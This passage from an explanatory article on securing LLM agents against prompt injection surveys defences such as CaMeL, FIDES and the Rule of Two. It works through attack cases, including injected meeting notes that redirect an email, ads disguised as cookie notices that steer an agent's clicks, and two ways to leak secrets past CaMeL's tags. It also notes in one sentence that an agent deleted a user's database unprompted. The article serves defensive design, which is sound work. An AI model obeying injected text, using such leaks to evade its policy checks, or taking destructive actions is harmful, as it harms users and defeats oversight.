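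A stricter boundary usually makes the agent less useful. Code in claude.ai can't touch the user's computer, so it can't fix a program there. Some developer tools don't work in Claude Code's sandbox, and any tool a developer exempts from it runs with the developer's full access. Hartman wants brokers to refuse all requests when the audit log is unavailable, which is safe but means that a logging fault stops work. He expects organisations under pressure to create undocumented ways around the broker, and proposes an emergency procedure that needs two people.

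The separation doesn't have to make agents slower. When Anthropic moved its hosted agents' control program out of the container where commands run, the median wait for a first response fell by roughly 60%, because sessions no longer had to wait for a container they might never use. A broker adds a step to each request, but this will rarely slow an agent much when it already spends several seconds generating a tool call.

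Isolating an agent well can hide its activity from security teams. Many companies install software that monitors each computer for suspicious programs and file changes. That software detects Cowork's virtual machine only as a single process and can't monitor what happens inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't live monitoring. A broker's log fills part of the gap by recording each request that needed a credential, but it won't show a command that alters files in the shared folder.

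## Designs in which untrusted text cannot choose the action

A credential broker keeps a key away from the model, but a hijacked agent can still ask the broker to use it. Some designs go further and prevent a successful injection from causing harm. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the principle behind them: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action, meaning one that harms the system or its surroundings. The agent's replies count as actions, since a link in a reply can carry data out.

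A developer can apply this principle even with a model that follows every injected instruction, but the agent can then do less. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current language models can be made reliably safe, so their designs restrict each agent to a known kind of task.

### Narrow tools

Restricting an agent's tools is the simplest first step, but it gives only partial protection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that tidies a user's files, for example by moving all the tax documents into one folder. Even if the assistant can only find and move files, rather than run any command, it can still find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

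A narrow tool fixes the purpose as well as the command. The letting agency's developer could replace three general tools like this:

| General tool | Narrow tool | What a hijacked agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Run any command | File a request, given its number and one of six folder names | Put requests in the wrong folder |
| Send any email | Acknowledge a request, given its number | Send unnecessary acknowledgements |
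| Search the tenants' database | Look up the boiler model for a request, given its number | Learn which boiler a tenant has |

Ordinary code in each tool checks the arguments before the tool acts. The folder must be one of the six, and the request must exist. The acknowledgement tool looks up the tenant's address itself, so the model cannot supply a different one.

Such checks restrict a value's form but not its origin. An attacker's email address is a valid email address, and an agent that emails new people needs a field for an address.

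### Six patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to organise an agent around the principle:

| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results | Requests that the developer didn't foresee, and any response to the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Changing course because of what the data says |
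| Map-reduce | An isolated model reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no; a later step combines the answers | Tasks that don't divide up by document |
| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans and uses tools; a quarantined model without tools reads outside text and returns its answer as a placeholder, which the privileged model can pass on but not read | Planning that depends on the text |
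| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Steps that the model didn't anticipate when it wrote the program |
| Context-minimisation | The system removes the user's message from the context window once the model has turned it into a query | Replies that draw on details missing from the query |

The patterns prevent different attacks. If a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to their boss, a plan made in advance contains one calendar lookup and one email to the boss's address. A hostile calendar entry can't add a recipient, but it can change the body of the email. With map-reduce, a hostile file can cause the system to class it as an invoice, as an ordinary fake invoice could, but it can't affect how the system treats other files.

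Context-minimisation defends against instructions in the user's own message. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add an instruction to offer a large discount. If the system turns the request into a database query and then deletes the message, the model doesn't see the instruction when it writes the quote. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns, because no single one is likely to be enough.

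### CaMeL

Willison proposed the fourth pattern in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind identified a gap in this pattern and designed a system called CaMeL to close it. Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains the gap with one of their examples. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

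In CaMeL, the privileged model reads only this request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter (an ordinary program that carries out code step by step) runs it. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL's designers call these tags capabilities, though they differ from the capabilities Hardy recommended, which give their holder access to something.

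| Step in the program | What carries it out | What the interpreter records |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch the notes | A tool | The text comes from a file that other people can edit |
| 2. Extract Bob's address from the notes | The quarantined model, which must return an email address | The address comes from the notes |
| 3. Extract the document's name from the notes | The quarantined model | The name comes from the notes |
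| 4. Fetch the document with that name | A tool | Who may read the document, and that the notes determined the choice |
| 5. Send the document to the address | A tool, if the policy allows it | The result of the call |

Suppose an attacker edits the notes, replacing Bob's address with their own and adding an instruction to email them every file in the user's storage. The instruction fails because the quarantined model has no tools and the program sends only one document. But the false address passes step 2 because it has the right form, so a plain Dual LLM system would send the document to the attacker.

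CaMeL checks a policy before step 5. In Willison's version, the agent may send email without asking only if the recipient is trusted. The attacker's address came from the notes and isn't one the user has approved, so the interpreter stops and asks the user. A policy could also check the document's list of permitted readers. If Bob can already open the document, the agent could send it to him without a prompt, while the attacker's address would still fail the check.

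The attacker can also change the document's name. If the new name belongs to another file that Bob may read, the policy allows the transfer and Bob receives the wrong document. The tags prevent a leak here, but they can't establish which document Bob asked for.

Dividing the work between the models can also help with privacy. The privileged model never receives the notes, so its provider doesn't either. Extracting an address is much easier than writing a program, so a small model on the user's own computer may be able to do it.

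### What CaMeL costs

The interpreter needs a policy for each tool that can do harm. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes these policies as Python functions that check a tool call and its arguments, then allow or deny the call with a reason. It adds rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time, because CaMeL's policies check each call separately. Such a rule could forbid an agent from emailing outsiders once it has opened the payroll, even if each call would be acceptable alone.

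CaMeL also needs tool documentation that specifies the form of each tool's output, because its privileged model has to write code for output it will never see. An ordinary agent can look at the output before deciding how to use it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of cooperating agents, reports that the standard tool descriptions in two benchmarks don't specify the form of the output. The researchers had to add this information before CaMeL could complete a reasonable share of tasks. They consider this a modest job that a developer does once for each set of tools.

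Estimates of how many tasks CaMeL can complete vary widely. The AgentDojo benchmark has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 pairings of a task with an attack. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL's designers found it completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injections of the kinds it is meant to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

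*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports a separate run of CaMeL's published code. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30%), while SecureClaw completed 59. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL to their test set-up and had an interest in the comparison, so 30% may be too low. But *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) also reports a large loss, with CaMeL's policy checks halving the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks it completed. A buyer should therefore ask for a completion rate with the policies switched on, preferably the ones they intend to use.

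### Information that escapes the tags

Garby and colleagues also found ways for information to escape CaMeL's tracking. One of them uses a trick known since the 1970s. Suppose a bank balance is secret, and the policy forbids any email to an outsider that depends on a secret. A program could do the following:

1. Set two public variables, A and B, to "true".
2. If the balance is above £10,000, set A to "false".
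3. If A is still "true", set B to "false".
4. If B is "true", email an outsider.

If the balance is high, step 2 changes A, and the interpreter marks A as secret. Step 3 then does nothing, so B is still "true" and still public, and the interpreter allows the email. If the balance is low, step 3 sets B to "false" and no email goes out. The outsider can tell whether the balance is above £10,000 by whether the email arrives. The interpreter misses this leak because it marks a variable only when an instruction changes it, and when the balance is high, the instruction that would change B doesn't run.

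The other leak comes from code around the interpreter that retries a program after a failure. Whether the policy blocked a run can reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question about a secret. One answer matters little, but each retry allows another question. Twenty answers can identify a balance in whole pounds up to about a million, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576.

An attacker would struggle to exploit either leak, because the program must contain the code that causes it, and CaMeL's privileged model writes the program from the user's request alone. The leaks matter more if the attacker's text gets into that request, as it did when the Anthropic employee pasted a stranger's prompt. The tags are then supposed to be a second barrier, which the leaks weaken.

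*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) supports both halves of this assessment with formal definitions. In a Dual LLM agent, an injection can't add a tool call, but tags that track data but not the program's branches aren't enough for every plan.

Garby and colleagues built an alternative, a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label. They proved in the proof checker Lean that untrusted or secret data can't influence protected actions unless the program explicitly reclassifies it. In 1,296 attacked runs on the banking tasks, two attacks succeeded, and in both the model had written a program that reclassified untrusted data as trusted. The proof covers how labels spread, but the model still decides when to override them. (The agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL does without its policy checks.)

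### Labels that combine

CaMeL's privileged model plans the whole task in advance. FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), chooses one step at a time, which makes it closer to an ordinary agent. It gives each piece of data an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can be a list of people who may read the data.

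When the agent combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result gets the stricter label on both counts:

- readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y), meaning only the people on both lists
- the result is trusted only if x and y are both trusted

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe may read a letting agency's rent ledger, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read a quote that a contractor has emailed. Only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both documents, and the summary is untrusted because the quote is.

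Nobody can reliably tell which sentences in a context window influenced a model's answer, so FIDES gives the answer the combined label of everything the model read. Costa and colleagues then apply two policies: a consequential tool call must come from trusted data, and information may go only to people allowed to read it. The second policy alone doesn't stop an injection, but it limits the harm it can do.

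With these rules alone, one email from a stranger would make the whole conversation untrusted, and the agent could do nothing consequential afterwards. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text in variables, as in the Dual LLM pattern, and leaves trusted text visible. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting:

1. The agent fetches the emails. The planning model sees only the names of the variables that hold their text.
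2. It asks a quarantined model whether there is a meeting request. The answer has to be yes or no.
3. It reads the answer. If the answer is yes, it asks the quarantined model to put the date, time and participants into another variable.
4. It calls the calendar tool with that variable, without reading the contents.

An attacker can cause a false event or prevent a real one, but a yes-or-no answer can't contain an instruction to forward the user's mail. The answer is still untrusted data, so the policy needs an exception for such short answers. The published tests of FIDES didn't use this exception. A developer who allows it should limit how many of these answers an attacker can influence in one session.

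Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies on. They also measured the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent without policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
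| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding text in variables let the agent complete some tasks that the policies would otherwise have blocked, except in travel, where the policies blocked little and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger OpenAI model, the completion rate for travel tasks rose to 68%. Current models would presumably do better, but only on tasks that the policy allows.

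The zero in the security test is weaker evidence than it appears because the researchers labeled the data to match the benchmark's attacks exactly, marking a field as untrusted if at least one attack used it. A company has no list of the fields that attacks will use in its own data. Narisetty and colleagues also warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted.

### Attacks that stay inside the plan

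An attacker who can't add an action may still influence which permitted action the agent takes. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues demonstrated this in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) with agents that operate a computer through its screen. Such an agent normally looks at the screen before every click, which CaMeL's privileged model can't do, so they had the model write a program with a branch for everything that might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. The programs had about 40 branches on average, compared with four for AgentDojo's tasks, and roughly half of each program never ran. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of strong unrestricted agents.

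The attack used an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. The program already had a branch for closing cookie notices. The quarantined model misidentified the ad as a cookie notice and returned its position, the interpreter clicked there, and the agent arrived at the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering.

The agents ran without CaMeL's policies, which would have been hard to write for agents that use a mouse. The same click can close a window or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen, whereas a policy for an email tool can check the recipient. An agent with narrow tools is therefore easier to protect with policies than one that uses a mouse.

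Narisetty and colleagues are concerned that researchers have mostly tested designs like CaMeL and FIDES on fixed collections of attacks. The same method made the 12 defences broken in *The Attacker Moves Second* look stronger than they were. Narisetty's team tried an adaptive attack on Progent, which checks each tool call's name and arguments against a set of rules. In the version they tested, a language model writes the rules and can loosen them during a task, so their attack presented the harmful action as a necessary step that somebody had already authorised.

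| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (share of test scenarios) | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User's tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did no better than the standard one, which is encouraging but weak evidence. The researchers tested a single handwritten adaptive attack on a small, older model, and the disguise may have made the instruction less persuasive to the agent. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools of this type, and they caution against treating the result as proof. They have not yet tested an attack that uses only permitted actions, as branch steering does.

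### The Rule of Two

Tracking every value takes a special interpreter or planner. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a rule that a developer can apply with a pencil. Until somebody finds a reliable way to detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
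- C: it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, such as a person's approval. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third property also includes changing things. Willison (2025) welcomed this addition in *New prompt injection papers*.

Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as "safe", but Willison soon pointed out that this pair can do harm even without private data, as when the letting agency's attacker gets the agent to delete requests. Meta has since changed the diagram, and it describes the rule as a supplement to principles such as least privilege. How the rule applies to this agent also depends on how broadly the developer reads B. If the list of requests counts as a "sensitive system", the agent has all three properties.

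Meta lets an agent start a new session with a fresh context window, which removes the old untrusted text. But memory notes carry over, so the developer would also have to treat any note the agent saved after reading outside text as untrusted input.

Meta also allows an agent to change its combination partway through a session. It might browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Any hostile text it read is still in the context window, but the agent can't send anything out. This works only if the agent program enforces the switch and the agent can't reverse it.

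When an agent needs all three properties, the rule relies on human approval, which Anthropic's 93% approval rate suggests has weaknesses. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning blindly and that approval works poorly for background jobs. The rule also doesn't address an agent's own mistakes, such as deleting Lemkin's database, which an agent did without being attacked.

Despite these gaps, the rule is a useful first test of a design because a team can apply it before writing any code. It does forbid many harmless combinations, since it treats the whole session roughly as FIDES would treat a single value.

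### The Agent Control Standard

Whatever rule a company chooses, the agent program needs a point where other software can enforce it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there. Each agent product has its own way of adding checks, so a company that uses several may have to write the same rule for each.

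OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* is meant to solve this. It specifies how agent platforms should provide hooks and how policies act through them, so that one rule can work with different agent programs while they run. BriefGlance's *Agent Control Standard Unveils Open Framework for AI Agent Governance* (2026) dates its launch to 27 May 2026 and describes three layers:

- Instrument provides the hooks where software can apply a policy.
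- Trace records what the agent does.
- Inspect keeps an up-to-date inventory of agents.

The hooks cover events such as receiving input, calling external tools and running code, according to BriefGlance's *New Open Standard Aims to Tame Autonomous AI Agents for Enterprise Use*. The standard is open source, and its launch announcement says no single company controls it. Microsoft has published a separate Agent Control Specification, also abbreviated ACS, with a similar purpose, so buyers should check which one a product supports.

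A copy of the Agent Control Standard project's roadmap lists work on monitoring and inventories first and then, for version 3, changes to MCP that would let a hook deny or modify a call. If that order still holds, early versions of the standard may be more useful for recording calls than for stopping them.

A standard hook also doesn't supply the information that CaMeL's policies need. It can report that the agent is about to email an address, but not whether the address came from the user or a web page. Narisetty and colleagues point out that a monitor with access only to a tool's inputs and outputs can't observe how the model turned untrusted text into an argument. The agent platform would have to label each value with its source and pass the labels to the hook. Without labels, a company can still enforce simpler rules, such as a list of approved recipients.

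### What has to be right

The firmest guarantee in these designs is that outside text can't add a tool call to a plan that was complete before the agent read the text. It doesn't depend on how persuasive the text is or how often an attacker tries, which makes it different in kind from a low attack success rate. The rest of the protection depends on people and code getting several things right:

| What has to be right | What can happen if it is wrong |
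|---|---|
| The planning model reads only trusted text | A prompt that the user pasted becomes part of the plan |
| Somebody has labelled each source correctly | An attacker's text counts as trusted |
| The policy matches what the company wants | The interpreter allows a harmful transfer or blocks ordinary work |
| The user judges exceptions carefully | The user approves the attacker's address |
| The interpreter follows every path that data can take | A secret escapes without its tag |

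Willison considers CaMeL the first credible defence that doesn't simply add more AI, but he is "deeply nervous" about asking ordinary users to think about policies. After two decades in application security, he still finds AWS's permission system hard to understand. A company can write policies for its employees, but somebody has to update them whenever a tool or a job changes.

Even with everything in that table in order, an injection can still corrupt text. If a hostile document makes the quarantined model write a false summary, the agent delivers it to the user as planned. A person who acts on the summary can then cause harm that the agent was prevented from causing. CaMeL explicitly does not aim to prevent this kind of corruption.

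### Tasks that stop working

These designs do worst on tasks in which the user wants outside text to decide what the agent does. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads. It does in 5% of the office tasks, 10% of the travel tasks, 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to open a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks most of these tasks, as intended.

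The letting agency has the same problem, because "Deal with this morning's requests" means doing what strangers' messages ask, within reason. The developer can let the quarantined model choose from a fixed list of responses, which would cover leaking taps and broken boilers, but a tenant with an unusual problem would have to wait for an employee. Narisetty and colleagues call such tasks the deepest open problem in the field, because the usual answer is to ask the user for approval each time.

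Benchmarks may understate how often this happens. *AgentDyn* (Li, 2026) criticises existing benchmarks for having simple tasks and no helpful instructions in outside text. A coding agent, for example, can't install a real project's software if it ignores every instruction in the documentation. AgentDyn has 60 open-ended tasks and 560 injection tests. Narisetty and colleagues report that researchers who used it to retest CaMeL and Progent found that suitable policies were hard to assign and that the defences blocked too much.

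These designs restrict coding agents the most. In the safest one that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues offer, the agent sees outside code only as a formal list of functions, with limits such as 30 characters for each name. It can't read the explanations and examples that programmers rely on when they use unfamiliar software. Most teams will probably let the agent read the documentation and rely on a sandbox to limit the damage from an attack.

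All these designs also need a developer who controls the whole agent. Willison notes that they don't help people who assemble their own agents by connecting tools from different sources. Those users have no interpreter to check where an address came from. He advises them to avoid the trifecta altogether.
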